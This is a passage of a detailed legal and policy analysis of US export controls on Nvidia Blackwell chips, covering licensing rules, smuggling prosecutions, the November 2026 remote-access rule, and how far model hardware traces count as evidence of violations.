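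Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, so a chip can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without entering the US. The EAR still cover it under the foreign direct product rule. This rule applies to foreign-made goods if their makers used certain US technology or software, or if the factory depends on equipment that is a product of US technology, as TSMC's factories do. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* extended the version of this rule for AI chips to more countries. Manufacturers assemble many AI servers in the United States, and the EAR cover those even without this rule.

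### Exports, reexports and transfers within a country

An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. All three can require a license, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*.

US export rules apply separately to each transfer of a chip. Suppose a distributor ships a B200 server from California to a genuine Malaysian customer, who sends it on to Shanghai, where a trader sells it to an AI developer. The export to Malaysia may have been lawful even though the reexport and the sale in Shanghai were not. The trader in Shanghai also needs a license under US law, even though, as Epoch AI observes, selling restricted chips inside China is not illegal under Chinese law.

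Neither training a model on a chip nor renting a chip that stays abroad is an export of the chip. The November 2026 rule on remote access covers such rentals separately.

### Two reasons a transfer can need a license

Sending Blackwell chips to China, Macau or dozens of other countries requires a license. Under the headquarters test, a license is also required, wherever the chips go, if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS introduced this test in its October 2023 rule, and it took effect on 17 November that year.

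| Recipient | Chips go to | Reason a license was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company | China | Destination and headquarters |
| Shanghai subsidiary of a Japanese company | China | Destination |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Malaysia | Headquarters |
| Malaysian company with no Chinese parent | Malaysia | None that BIS was enforcing before November 2026 |

The rule in the last row changed just after DePue's report. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a license requirement for advanced chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), with an exemption for buyers that have US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. All six Blackwell models had been released before the announcement.

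A customer's headquarters is harder to check than a delivery address. Trade lawyers expect exporters will need to identify who owns and manages their customers before shipping, according to Hoodline's *Feds Move to Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026).

### The gap that worried US officials

In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created a worldwide license requirement for the most powerful chips and moved the headquarters test for those chips into the same part of the regulations. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. Exporters then had to work out whether BIS was still enforcing the older headquarters test.

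BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. It said that the headquarters test still applied worldwide because it was older than the Diffusion Rule, and that exporters should continue to apply for licenses. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains in *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that questions from industry had prompted the guidance.

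US officials feared that Chinese companies had already used this gap. Stanciuc gives Alibaba as an example of a company that could have bought Blackwell servers legally through subsidiaries in most other countries. Under BIS's interpretation, such purchases required a license because the requirement never lapsed.

BIS seems to have the better legal argument. A promise not to enforce a rule doesn't repeal it, and this promise covered only what was new in the Diffusion Rule. But in December 2025 a seller could plausibly have believed that it needed no license to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. Years earlier, a commenter had told BIS that only a small group of experts could fully understand its first chip rule, though BIS rejected the criticism.

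The status of BIS's promise was also uncertain. A Japanese-language note from Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that the guidance came just after a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that its non-enforcement policy required. That finding does not affect the headquarters test, which predates both the policy and the Diffusion Rule.

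The models DePue examined (DeepSeek's V4 models, MiniMax-M3 and Kimi K3) all came out between April and July 2026, after months of training. If foreign subsidiaries bought the chips for these models, they probably bought most of them before BIS published its guidance.

### Licenses for the H200 and for Blackwell

A license requirement is not a ban, but BIS reviews most applications for powerful chips bound for China under a presumption of denial. It refuses them unless the applicant can give it a strong reason not to. A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026 made an exception for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. BIS now considers those applications case by case if the chip is below two limits:

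| | Limit | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 21,000 | About 15,800 | About 36,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | 6,500 | 4,800 | About 8,000 |

The B200 and the other Blackwell chips in DePue's results exceed both limits, so the presumption of denial still applies to all of them.

The H200 exception is itself narrow. It covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The exporter has to show, among other things, that:

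- the sales won't delay orders from US customers;
- the total computing power of the chips sent to China and Macau is no more than half of what US customers have received of the same product;
- an independent US laboratory will test each shipment, though it may test only a sample.

Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad. A Chinese company is therefore more likely to get a license for an H200 in Shanghai than for the same chip in Malaysia.

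If the recipient rents out its H200s, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will share model weights trained on them with undisclosed users unless BIS permits it. Taken literally, this condition would prevent customers from releasing open-weight models trained on the chips, since anyone can download those models.

Exceptions to the license requirement are unlikely to apply either. BIS created one for some advanced chips in 2023, Notified Advanced Computing, but it doesn't cover data-center chips as powerful as Blackwell. The May 2026 guidance mentions a few others, but nothing public suggests that any of them covered chips for these four companies.

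### License confidentiality

Unemployment Labs notes that no Blackwell license has been reported, but this is weak evidence on its own. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, requires the government to keep licenses and license applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

The D.C. Circuit quotes a similar clause from the previous statute in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003). In *Lessner*, an earlier case available on Justia, the Commerce Department refused to identify license holders. It had promised them confidentiality, and argued that their names, combined with other information, could reveal competitively significant facts. So there is no public register where someone could look up a Blackwell license.

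News of licenses does get out, however. Hoodline cites a Reuters report that the US had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese firms before Nvidia had delivered any chips. A Blackwell license for a leading Chinese developer would be bigger news, and a company is free to announce its own license, so the lack of any report is some evidence that no such license exists. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 10% chance that a license existed and an 80% chance that it would have become public if it did. Hearing nothing would then lower the chance that it exists to about 2%.

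For DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the evidence against a license goes beyond the lack of any reported one. Kratsios, the White House official who accused Moonshot AI, could presumably have found out whether it had a license. A senior official also raised DeepSeek's chips as a concern with Reuters, which would be odd if the Commerce Department had approved them. For MiniMax and Ant Group, the argument against a license depends on the presumption of denial and the lack of any reported license.

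### Who can be liable

The company that ships the chips without a license is the most obvious candidate for having broken the rules. A reseller that sends them on to China is responsible for that reexport, and a trader who sells them inside China is responsible for that transfer.

A buyer or user can also break the rules without shipping anything. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone from buying, storing, financing, servicing or using goods covered by the EAR if they know that a violation involving those goods has occurred or is about to occur. An AI developer can therefore violate US rules by training a model on a server it knows was smuggled.

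"Knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if someone deliberately ignores the facts or avoids learning them. BIS publishes lists of "red flags" that exporters should look into, and its October 2023 rule added five. An unlikely customer is a typical warning sign. According to EconoTimes, US prosecutors in a Tampa, Florida, case say the supposed buyer of chips bound for China was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a property deal.

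BIS wrote that, until further notice, its May 2026 guidance does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using or servicing their chips if they otherwise follow the EAR. Baker McKenzie reads this as a partial exception to General Prohibition 10 and notes that BIS didn't define who counts as a bona fide operator. The exception covers what operators do with chips they already have and does not excuse the original sale.

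Penalties and the standard of proof depend on whether the case is civil or criminal:

| | Civil case | Criminal case |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Usually irrelevant for an unlicensed export; knowledge for a buyer or user | Willfulness |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Maximum penalty for each violation | $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher | 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

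A violation is generally willful if the person knew the conduct was unlawful, even without knowing which regulation it broke. An exporter that misunderstood the headquarters test could therefore face a civil penalty but would have a good defense against a criminal charge. In civil cases, BIS can also bar a company from dealing in US goods, which may be its most useful penalty against a company in China that US courts cannot easily reach.

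Trying to export chips illegally is a crime even if the chips never reach their destination. The Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* reports that prosecutors estimated only about $50 million worth reached China.

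### Chips shipped into China

If the Blackwell chips behind one of the six models were in China, a violation is close to certain. Conditions 1 to 3 would be easily met, because the chips are controlled, somebody shipped them there, and sending them to China requires a license whoever owns them. Condition 4 would very likely be met too, given the presumption of denial for license applications.

It would still be unclear who committed the violation. Nvidia and the server maker may have sold the hardware to a buyer in Southeast Asia that seemed genuine, so the violation could have begun with that buyer. The AI developer that ended up with the hardware would be liable only if it knew of the violation. A Chinese developer that bought Blackwell servers from a local trader would find it hard to claim ignorance, because the restrictions are well known and a small trader is very unlikely to have a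 license. But an investigator would need evidence of what the developer's managers knew, such as messages or contracts.

### Chips bought abroad by a Chinese subsidiary

If a Singapore subsidiary of one of the four companies instead bought the chips and kept them in Malaysia, the destination alone would not have required a license that BIS was enforcing at the time. The headquarters test would have required one, so an unlicensed sale would be a violation on BIS's reading of the rules.

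The seller would face questions first because it exported the chips. For a sale between May 2025 and May 2026, it could say that it had misread the rules, which would make a criminal case difficult unless its own records showed that it had understood them. A sale after 31 May 2026 would be much harder to excuse. The subsidiary could be the main culprit if it had hidden its Chinese parent from the seller.

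Physical evidence would be easier to get than in a smuggling case, because the chips would be at the location listed in the paperwork. The dispute would be about who owned the chips and what each party understood. If an independent company owned them and only rented them to the Chinese developer, the headquarters test would not cover the sale in the same way, because the recipient would not be Chinese.

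### The Supermicro case

The largest US prosecution over AI chips, made public in March 2026, shows how much evidence a criminal case requires. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. The buyer then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China.

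| What prosecutors have to prove | What they allege |
|---|---|
| The servers were controlled goods | They contained B200, H100 and H200 chips |
| The servers went to China | The defendants and their partners exchanged encrypted messages about quantities and delivery locations in China |
| No license covered the exports | Neither the defendants nor the manufacturer ever had one |
| The defendants acted willfully | They forged documents and deceived inspectors |

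When Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious of the orders, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data-center space, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The staff recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say that the inspectors saw dummies and that the real machines were already in China.

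Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummy servers and their boxes. The footage helps prosecutors because people who believe they are acting lawfully have no obvious reason to relabel dummy servers.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant and says that the three men deceived it.

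Prosecutors built this case from orders, messages, leases and video. They don't have to show what anyone in China did with the servers. None of the three defendants worked for an AI developer.

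## Renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China

If the companies behind the six models rented their Blackwell chips abroad, there may have been no violation. The EAR apply when somebody ships a chip across a border or gives it a new user or use. From 2009 onward, BIS took the view that renting out computing power does neither. As a result, a Chinese company that could not legally buy one of Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on it, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes.

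A new rule ended this for large rentals on 19 November 2026. All six models had been released by then, so their legality depends on the older law and how BIS now interprets it.

### The 2009 and 2014 opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answers companies' questions about how the EAR apply to their business and publishes some of the answers as advisory opinions. One from January 2009 covers cloud computing, in which customers store data or run programs on a provider's machines (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), BIS concluded that providing computing capacity is a service and not by itself an export. The EAR therefore did not apply to the service.

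The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) restated this in response to a question about online stores whose customers use software without downloading it. A provider still had to follow the rules for any controlled software or technology it sent to a customer. It also remained responsible for what it knew, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*.

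The reasoning applies at any scale, although nobody who wrote to BIS in 2008 or 2014 was asking about thousands of chips training a single model. Whether a customer uses one processor for an hour or 3,000 for three months, the chips stay in the same building and belong to the same owner. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley Rein, says that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in countries to which exporting the hardware would require a license.

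Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent bought 2,500 GB200s in late 2025 and rented them to a developer in Beijing. The sale to Malaysia needed no license that BIS was enforcing, and the rental was a service. On this view, no controlled chip went to a Chinese recipient. The developer could then copy the finished weights to China. The Diffusion Rule created a control on certain model weights, but BIS never enforced it.

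Advisory opinions offer limited protection because each one answers a particular question on particular facts. Nixon Peabody noted in 2011 that the cloud opinions covered only a limited range of scenarios. BIS can also change its position, although punishing a company for relying on one it had held publicly for almost 18 years would be awkward.

### Rentals that could already break the rules

Renting chips did not resolve an earlier export violation, because General Prohibition 10 also covers data center operators and their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) gives the example of an operator that violates the prohibition by knowingly buying chips exported without a required license, even if the chips had already left the United States.

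The purpose of the training could also matter. In May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it also published a policy statement on training AI models, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* summarizes. BIS warned that an exporter may need a license if it knows that a data center will use its chips to train a model for a Chinese company, and that the model is meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data center that already has the chips may also need a license if it begins using them to train such a model.

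That probably doesn't cover the six models, which are general-purpose. The Chinese military could later use them, since anyone can download them, but that doesn't show that the exporter knew they were being trained for a military.

BIS also told exporters to look more closely at data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, or about 5,000 to 6,700 chips at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each. By DePue's best estimates, even the cluster for Kimi K3 would have needed only 3 to 6 megawatts, so it might not have received this extra scrutiny unless it was part of a larger site.

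A third restriction depends on the customer. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that can receive most US goods, in any country, only under a license. The list covers goods, so selling a computing service to a listed company did not count as an export. But if a listed company was the real end user of a shipment, the shipment would still need a license even if the invoice named a data center.

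When BIS licensed chips, it could set conditions on remote use. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) notes that under the January 2026 policy for the H200, recipients must screen their customers to keep listed companies and parties tied to foreign militaries from getting remote access. Such conditions gave BIS no control over a data center whose chips needed no license.

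### What a data center needs under the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds a new section to the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. A license is now necessary when:

1. somebody exports, reexports or transfers within a country advanced AI chips or computers that contain them;
2. that party knows that the chips will go into a data center;
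3. the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, directly or indirectly;
4. the computing power is for a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

The rule still doesn't define computing power as an export. It applies to the hardware based on how the data center will use it, which is why Wiley Rein says the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The rule is also much broader than the May 2025 policy. It covers running finished models as well as training them, and an investigator no longer has to show a military purpose, only the amount of computing and where the customer is based.

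If a data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a license for the change of use, even if the chips were bought for an innocent purpose. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), this also applies when the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale.

Splitting the chips between sites may not help either. The rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which are facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two sites training one model must constantly exchange updates, so it would be hard to argue that they were not linked. The argument would be stronger for two unconnected data centers running separate jobs. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS could treat those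 sites as one.

BIS will consider applications case by case, which is more favorable than the presumption of denial for shipping a Blackwell chip to China. Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are exempt. This exemption could matter for ByteDance's Blackwell chips in Malaysia, but it would not cover training a language model like the six that DePue identified.

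Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions." The rule also gives certain shipments already on their way a 30-day allowance.

A second part of the rule requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who the customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. It exempts buyers with US headquarters only if the exporter reports the sales. A Malaysian operator may therefore need a license even if all its customers are Malaysian. This part doesn't cover a data center in Germany, which would still need a license to supply a Chinese developer above the threshold. The Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip controls on countries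 that tolerate evasion.

The rule is "interim final," which means it took effect before BIS asked for public comments. The comment period runs to 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or how it adds up linked sites.

Suppliers have already reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told the companies that build its servers to stop supplying the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks have paused related loans, and that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

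### How many Blackwell chips reach the threshold

The number of chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP depends on their rating. For a B200, at about 36,000 TPP, the result is

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

The B200's TPP rating is the same for 16-bit and 4-bit numbers because it processes 4-bit numbers four times as fast. Nvidia made the B300 especially fast at 4-bit calculations, so its 4-bit rating is higher than its 16-bit rating. TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest result, so the B300's rating can reach about 60,000. This is consistent with IFP's figure for a chip with half a B300's performance.

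| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| B300 and GB300 | Up to 60,000 | About 200 |

Under this provision, a data center could give Chinese customers access to at most 41 eight-chip B200 servers or four 72-chip GB200 racks without a license.

DePue's estimates for the five training clusters are mostly well above that threshold. The next table shows them as multiples of it, using the B200's rating for models with 148 SMs and the GB200's for those with 152. Each is the lower rating of the two possible chips.

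| Model | Smallest cluster | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 3.3 times the threshold | 6.7 to 10 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5 times | 6.7 to 8.3 times |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1.3 times | 3.7 to 5.5 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.75 times | 3 to 4.5 times |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

If the rule had been in force, a data center would have needed a license to rent out a cluster of the most likely size for any of the five models. This is less certain for the two smallest models, because the low end of DePue's range for each is below the limit if the chips were B200s.

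A patient developer could also use fewer chips for longer. The threshold corresponds to about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on B200s or GB200s, or 2.6 × 10^17 at the 35% efficiency DePue assumes. At that speed, training would take about:

- 110 days for DeepSeek-V4-Flash;
- 14 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro;
- more than two and a half years for Kimi K3.

A developer could train a model like V4-Flash on a rental below the rule's threshold, but training one like K3 that way would take so long that competitors would have moved on to newer models long before it finished.

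### Whether BIS accepts that earlier rentals were lawful

Much of the new rule suggests that the controls did not cover large rentals until now. BIS describes the restrictions as new and says it is "imposing" them. It also gives existing services 90 days to get a license, and the stated consequence of missing the deadline is future restrictions, not a penalty for past service. This would be strangely lenient if BIS thought all of these rentals had been illegal from the start.

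Other wording points toward a stricter view. BIS calls the new requirement "a logical extension of existing controls" and describes those controls as requiring a license to export advanced chips "for" entities headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent. Its May 2026 guidance instead refers to exports "to" such entities.

The difference could matter if a Malaysian company buys chips and rents them to a Beijing developer. The export is *to* the Malaysian company, but BIS could argue that it was *for* the developer, particularly if the company ordered the chips only after the developer had signed a contract. Under that reading, the rental would still be a service, but the shipment would have needed a license. However, "for" may just be loose drafting, and BIS does not state this argument in the passage.

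Morrison Foerster says the rule contains claims about the legal status of earlier data center deployments that Chinese-headquartered companies used remotely. The firm calls these claims "significant but contestable" and suggests that companies consider raising their concerns with BIS, directly or in the public comments. Wiley Rein says US controls did not bar such access before the rule, which is hard to reconcile with any broad claim that the earlier deployments were illegal.

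An operator defending an old rental could cite the 2009 opinion and BIS's own description of the restrictions as new. BIS could reply that the opinion was about a service and never excused an unlicensed shipment of hardware. For an ordinary rental from an independent company, the operator seems to have the better argument, because BIS had years to tell exporters that a Chinese tenant made a sale to a Malaysian data center unlawful, and its published opinions suggested otherwise. The operator's argument is weaker if someone built and equipped the data center for one Chinese customer.

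The rule's claims about what earlier rules had always meant might also carry less weight in court because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule, though it did issue the rule under its own name. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

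The legality of overseas rental before November 2026 is therefore not fully settled. BIS had long treated the service as outside the EAR, and the industry relied on this, but BIS may now dispute whether some of the chip shipments used to provide it were lawful. No court appears to have ruled on the question. A criminal case would be difficult because willfulness would be hard to prove against an exporter that followed BIS's published opinions. A civil case is more plausible because BIS usually doesn't have to prove what an unlicensed exporter knew. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case, though Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) says Congress may extend this to ten.

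### Long leases, fronts and training that continued after the rule

If the Beijing developer rents the whole Malaysian data center for five years and nobody else can use it, the arrangement is still a computing service on paper. But the 2009 opinion was about customers who ran programs on a provider's machines, and the arrangement looks less like that as the developer gains control of the hardware. Signs of control include who can enter the building, replace a chip, or remove the servers when the lease ends, and whether the developer can buy the servers for a token sum.

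These details matter because a change of end user within a country counts as a transfer under the EAR. If the lease effectively handed the chips to a company headquartered in China, the headquarters test required a license even before November 2026. An operator has a good defense if it runs the machines itself and could give them to another customer, but a much weaker one if it only holds the title while the developer's engineers run the site. Exclusive use alone probably wasn't enough to count as a transfer, since a customer can be the only user of a machine without controlling it.

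An operator might also be a front. If its ultimate parent was Chinese, selling it the chips required a license under the headquarters test, regardless of the rental contract. The case is harder if a Malaysian citizen legally owns the company but a Chinese developer finances and directs it. Under the new rule, exporters and data centers are to check for direct or indirect ownership "or control" by Chinese parties. For older sales, investigators would have to show that the Malaysian owner was a nominee, or that the chips were really going to the developer.

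BIS promised in May 2026 not to make "bona fide" data center operators stop using their chips, but that promise would also do little to protect a front company. If the company lied to the seller about its owner, it would struggle to show good faith. Evidence of the lie would help prosecutors prove willfulness, which is otherwise the hardest part of a criminal case over rented chips.

A developer could also have initialized a model before the rule and trained it afterward. The trace reflects the initialization, while the license requirement depends on when the data center provides the computing power:

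| Rental above 12,000,000 TPP | Position under the new rule |
|---|---|
| Ended before 19 November 2026 | Only the older law applies |
| Began before the rule, continues in January 2027 | Inside the 90-day period |
| Began before the rule, continues in March 2027 | The data center needs a license |
| Begins in December 2026 | A license is necessary from the start |

Kimi K3.1-Pro appears to start from K3's weights, so its trace probably dates from months before its release. If Moonshot AI trains another version from the same weights in the summer of 2027, that model could carry a trace from early 2026 even though the new rule would cover all of the 2027 training.

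### A Blackwell trace in a model started after the rule

A Blackwell trace would be more suspicious in a model started in, say, March 2027 than it is in the six models, because a large, unlicensed rental in Malaysia would no longer be an innocent explanation. The remaining innocent explanations would be a data center with a license, a rental below the threshold, or some arrangement the rule doesn't cover.

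But the trace alone would still not show a violation. One B200 can create the starting weights of a very large model. A Chinese company could rent one for an afternoon, copy the weights back to China, and train the model on Hopper or Huawei chips. The rental would need no license under the new provision, because one B200 is 0.3% of the threshold.

This makes premise 2, that Blackwell chips also did the training, relevant to whether a rental was illegal. The premise doesn't affect whether smuggling a chip is illegal, but for a rental the amount of computing power is now part of the offense. An investigator would have to show that the data center provided more than 12,000,000 TPP, and the model's size would be useful evidence of that. If a model as large as Kimi K3, released within a year of its predecessor, had a Blackwell trace and was also trained on Blackwell, it would be very hard to believe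 that an unlicensed rental had stayed below the threshold. With the same trace in a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a rental below the threshold would be quite plausible.

Because the trace has no date, it will also take a while before anyone can be confident that a model falls under the new rule. A large model released in February 2027 could easily have started training before November. Models released after mid-2027 with seeds that don't appear in earlier models would be better candidates.

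### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would extend the Export Control Reform Act to some kinds of remote access to controlled goods, including AI chips in the cloud, and let the Commerce Department require licenses for that access. The House passed it by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an article by Introl, a data center services company. The bill is not yet law. The Senate had not acted by the spring, and Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation on 4 December.

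The House vote is some evidence that lawmakers thought existing law did not clearly cover remote access, though Congress sometimes passes bills to confirm powers an agency already has. The November rule avoids the problem by controlling the hardware, and it achieves much of what the bill's supporters wanted.

The rule leaves at least one large gap. Selling a chip within the United States is not an export, so a Chinese company can build a data center there, fill it with Blackwell chips and use them from Beijing. Nanos and colleagues still described this as legal two weeks after the rule took effect. A model trained that way would carry the same 148- or 152-SM trace as one trained on smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia. The bill could close the gap because it would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to chips as well as their shipment.

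## How much the traces count as evidence of a violation

DePue's findings can't prove a violation, because smuggled and rented servers leave identical traces. The findings are still evidence of a violation, because an observation supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A Blackwell trace is far more likely from a company that smuggled Blackwell chips than from one that never used any. But the trace supports lawful rental just as strongly.

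### From 30% to 50%

Suppose that before DePue published, someone thought there was a 30% chance that a particular Chinese developer had used smuggled Blackwell chips, a 30% chance that it had lawfully rented them abroad, and a 40% chance that it had used none. These numbers are made up to show the logic.

Finding a Blackwell trace removes the third possibility. The other two have to add up to 100%, so:

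chance of smuggling = 30% ÷ (30% + 30%) = 50%

The trace raises the probability of smuggling from 30% to 50%, but it does the same for rental. The odds between the two stay at 1 to 1, and a match with a higher sigma would not change them.

The result depends heavily on what one believed at the start:

| Smuggled, before | Rented, before | No Blackwell, before | Smuggled, after | Rented, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
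| 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 17% | 83% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 83% | 17% |
| 45% | 45% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who already believed US officials' accusations against DeepSeek would learn little about smuggling from the trace, as in the fourth row. The last row is closer to the case of MiniMax or Ant Group, which nobody had publicly accused. In that row the trace raises the probability of smuggling tenfold, so DePue's findings matter most for the two companies about which the least is known.

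The trace doesn't completely rule out the third possibility, that the company had no Blackwell chips, because copied weights, AMD chips or imitation software could also produce it. This hardly changes the result. If a company with Blackwell chips left a readable trace 80% of the time, and a company without them produced one 1% of the time, the chance of smuggling in the original example would be 49.6% instead of 50%.

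Distinguishing smuggling from rental takes evidence that is more likely under one than the other, such as an official's statement that the chips are in Inner Mongolia. If such a statement were four times as likely if the chips were smuggled as if they were rented, it would move even odds of smuggling to 4 to 1, raising the probability from 50% to 80%.

The example also leaves out chips that a Chinese company bought through a foreign subsidiary. On BIS's reading of the rules, those purchases needed a license. Suppose the starting probabilities were 30% for smuggled chips, 10% for chips bought abroad without a license, 20% for lawfully rented chips and 40% for no Blackwell chips. The trace would then raise the probability of a violation from 40% to 67%.

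### What the traces are enough for

Whether 50% or 67% is enough depends on what someone wants to do with it.

| Use of the evidence | What the decision requires | What the traces contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | A reason to look | Enough on their own |
| Denying a license | A judgment that the deal is too risky | A reason to question the applicant |
| Civil penalty | Proof that a named party's violation is more likely than not | Supporting evidence |
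| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, usually including willfulness | Supporting evidence |
| Change of policy | No fixed standard | Evidence that Chinese developers can use Blackwell |

Opening an inquiry takes little evidence. Senator Tom Cotton (2025) relied on press reports when he asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed, the Singapore chip buyer, four days after a New York Times article about it. DePue's measurements are at least as good a reason for an inquiry, but they concern six AI models and don't identify a middleman, whereas Cotton had a suspected middleman and no particular model.

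The traces would make little difference to an application for a license to ship Blackwell chips to China, because BIS already presumes it will refuse. They could matter where BIS decides case by case. If a data center in Malaysia applied under the November 2026 rule to supply Moonshot AI, BIS could ask where Moonshot got its earlier Blackwell computing and treat a refusal to answer as a risk, without having to prove that anything illegal had happened.

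A civil penalty requires a more than 50% chance that a violation occurred, so the worked example, at exactly 50%, falls just short. The main problem is that BIS has to charge a particular party with a particular transfer. Even a 90% chance that somebody smuggled the chips behind DeepSeek's V4 models would not justify fining any one of several resellers that might have done it.

Criminal cases also depend on what people knew. After Jensen Huang's closed-door House interview, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). The phrase matters legally because deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowledge under the export rules. However, the accusation was a politician's judgment, and a Chinese model's weights can't show what anyone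 at Nvidia knew.

Lawmakers can act on a risk without finding anyone guilty. Even if all four companies rented their chips lawfully, the traces would show that the controls had not kept Blackwell computing away from leading Chinese developers. Which remedy makes sense depends partly on whether the chips were smuggled or rented. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China into law for at least 18 months, making it harder for the government to loosen them during that time. But it wouldn't by itself stop smugglers, who don't apply for licenses, or customers who rent chips abroad, who don't import any.

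### Official use of the findings

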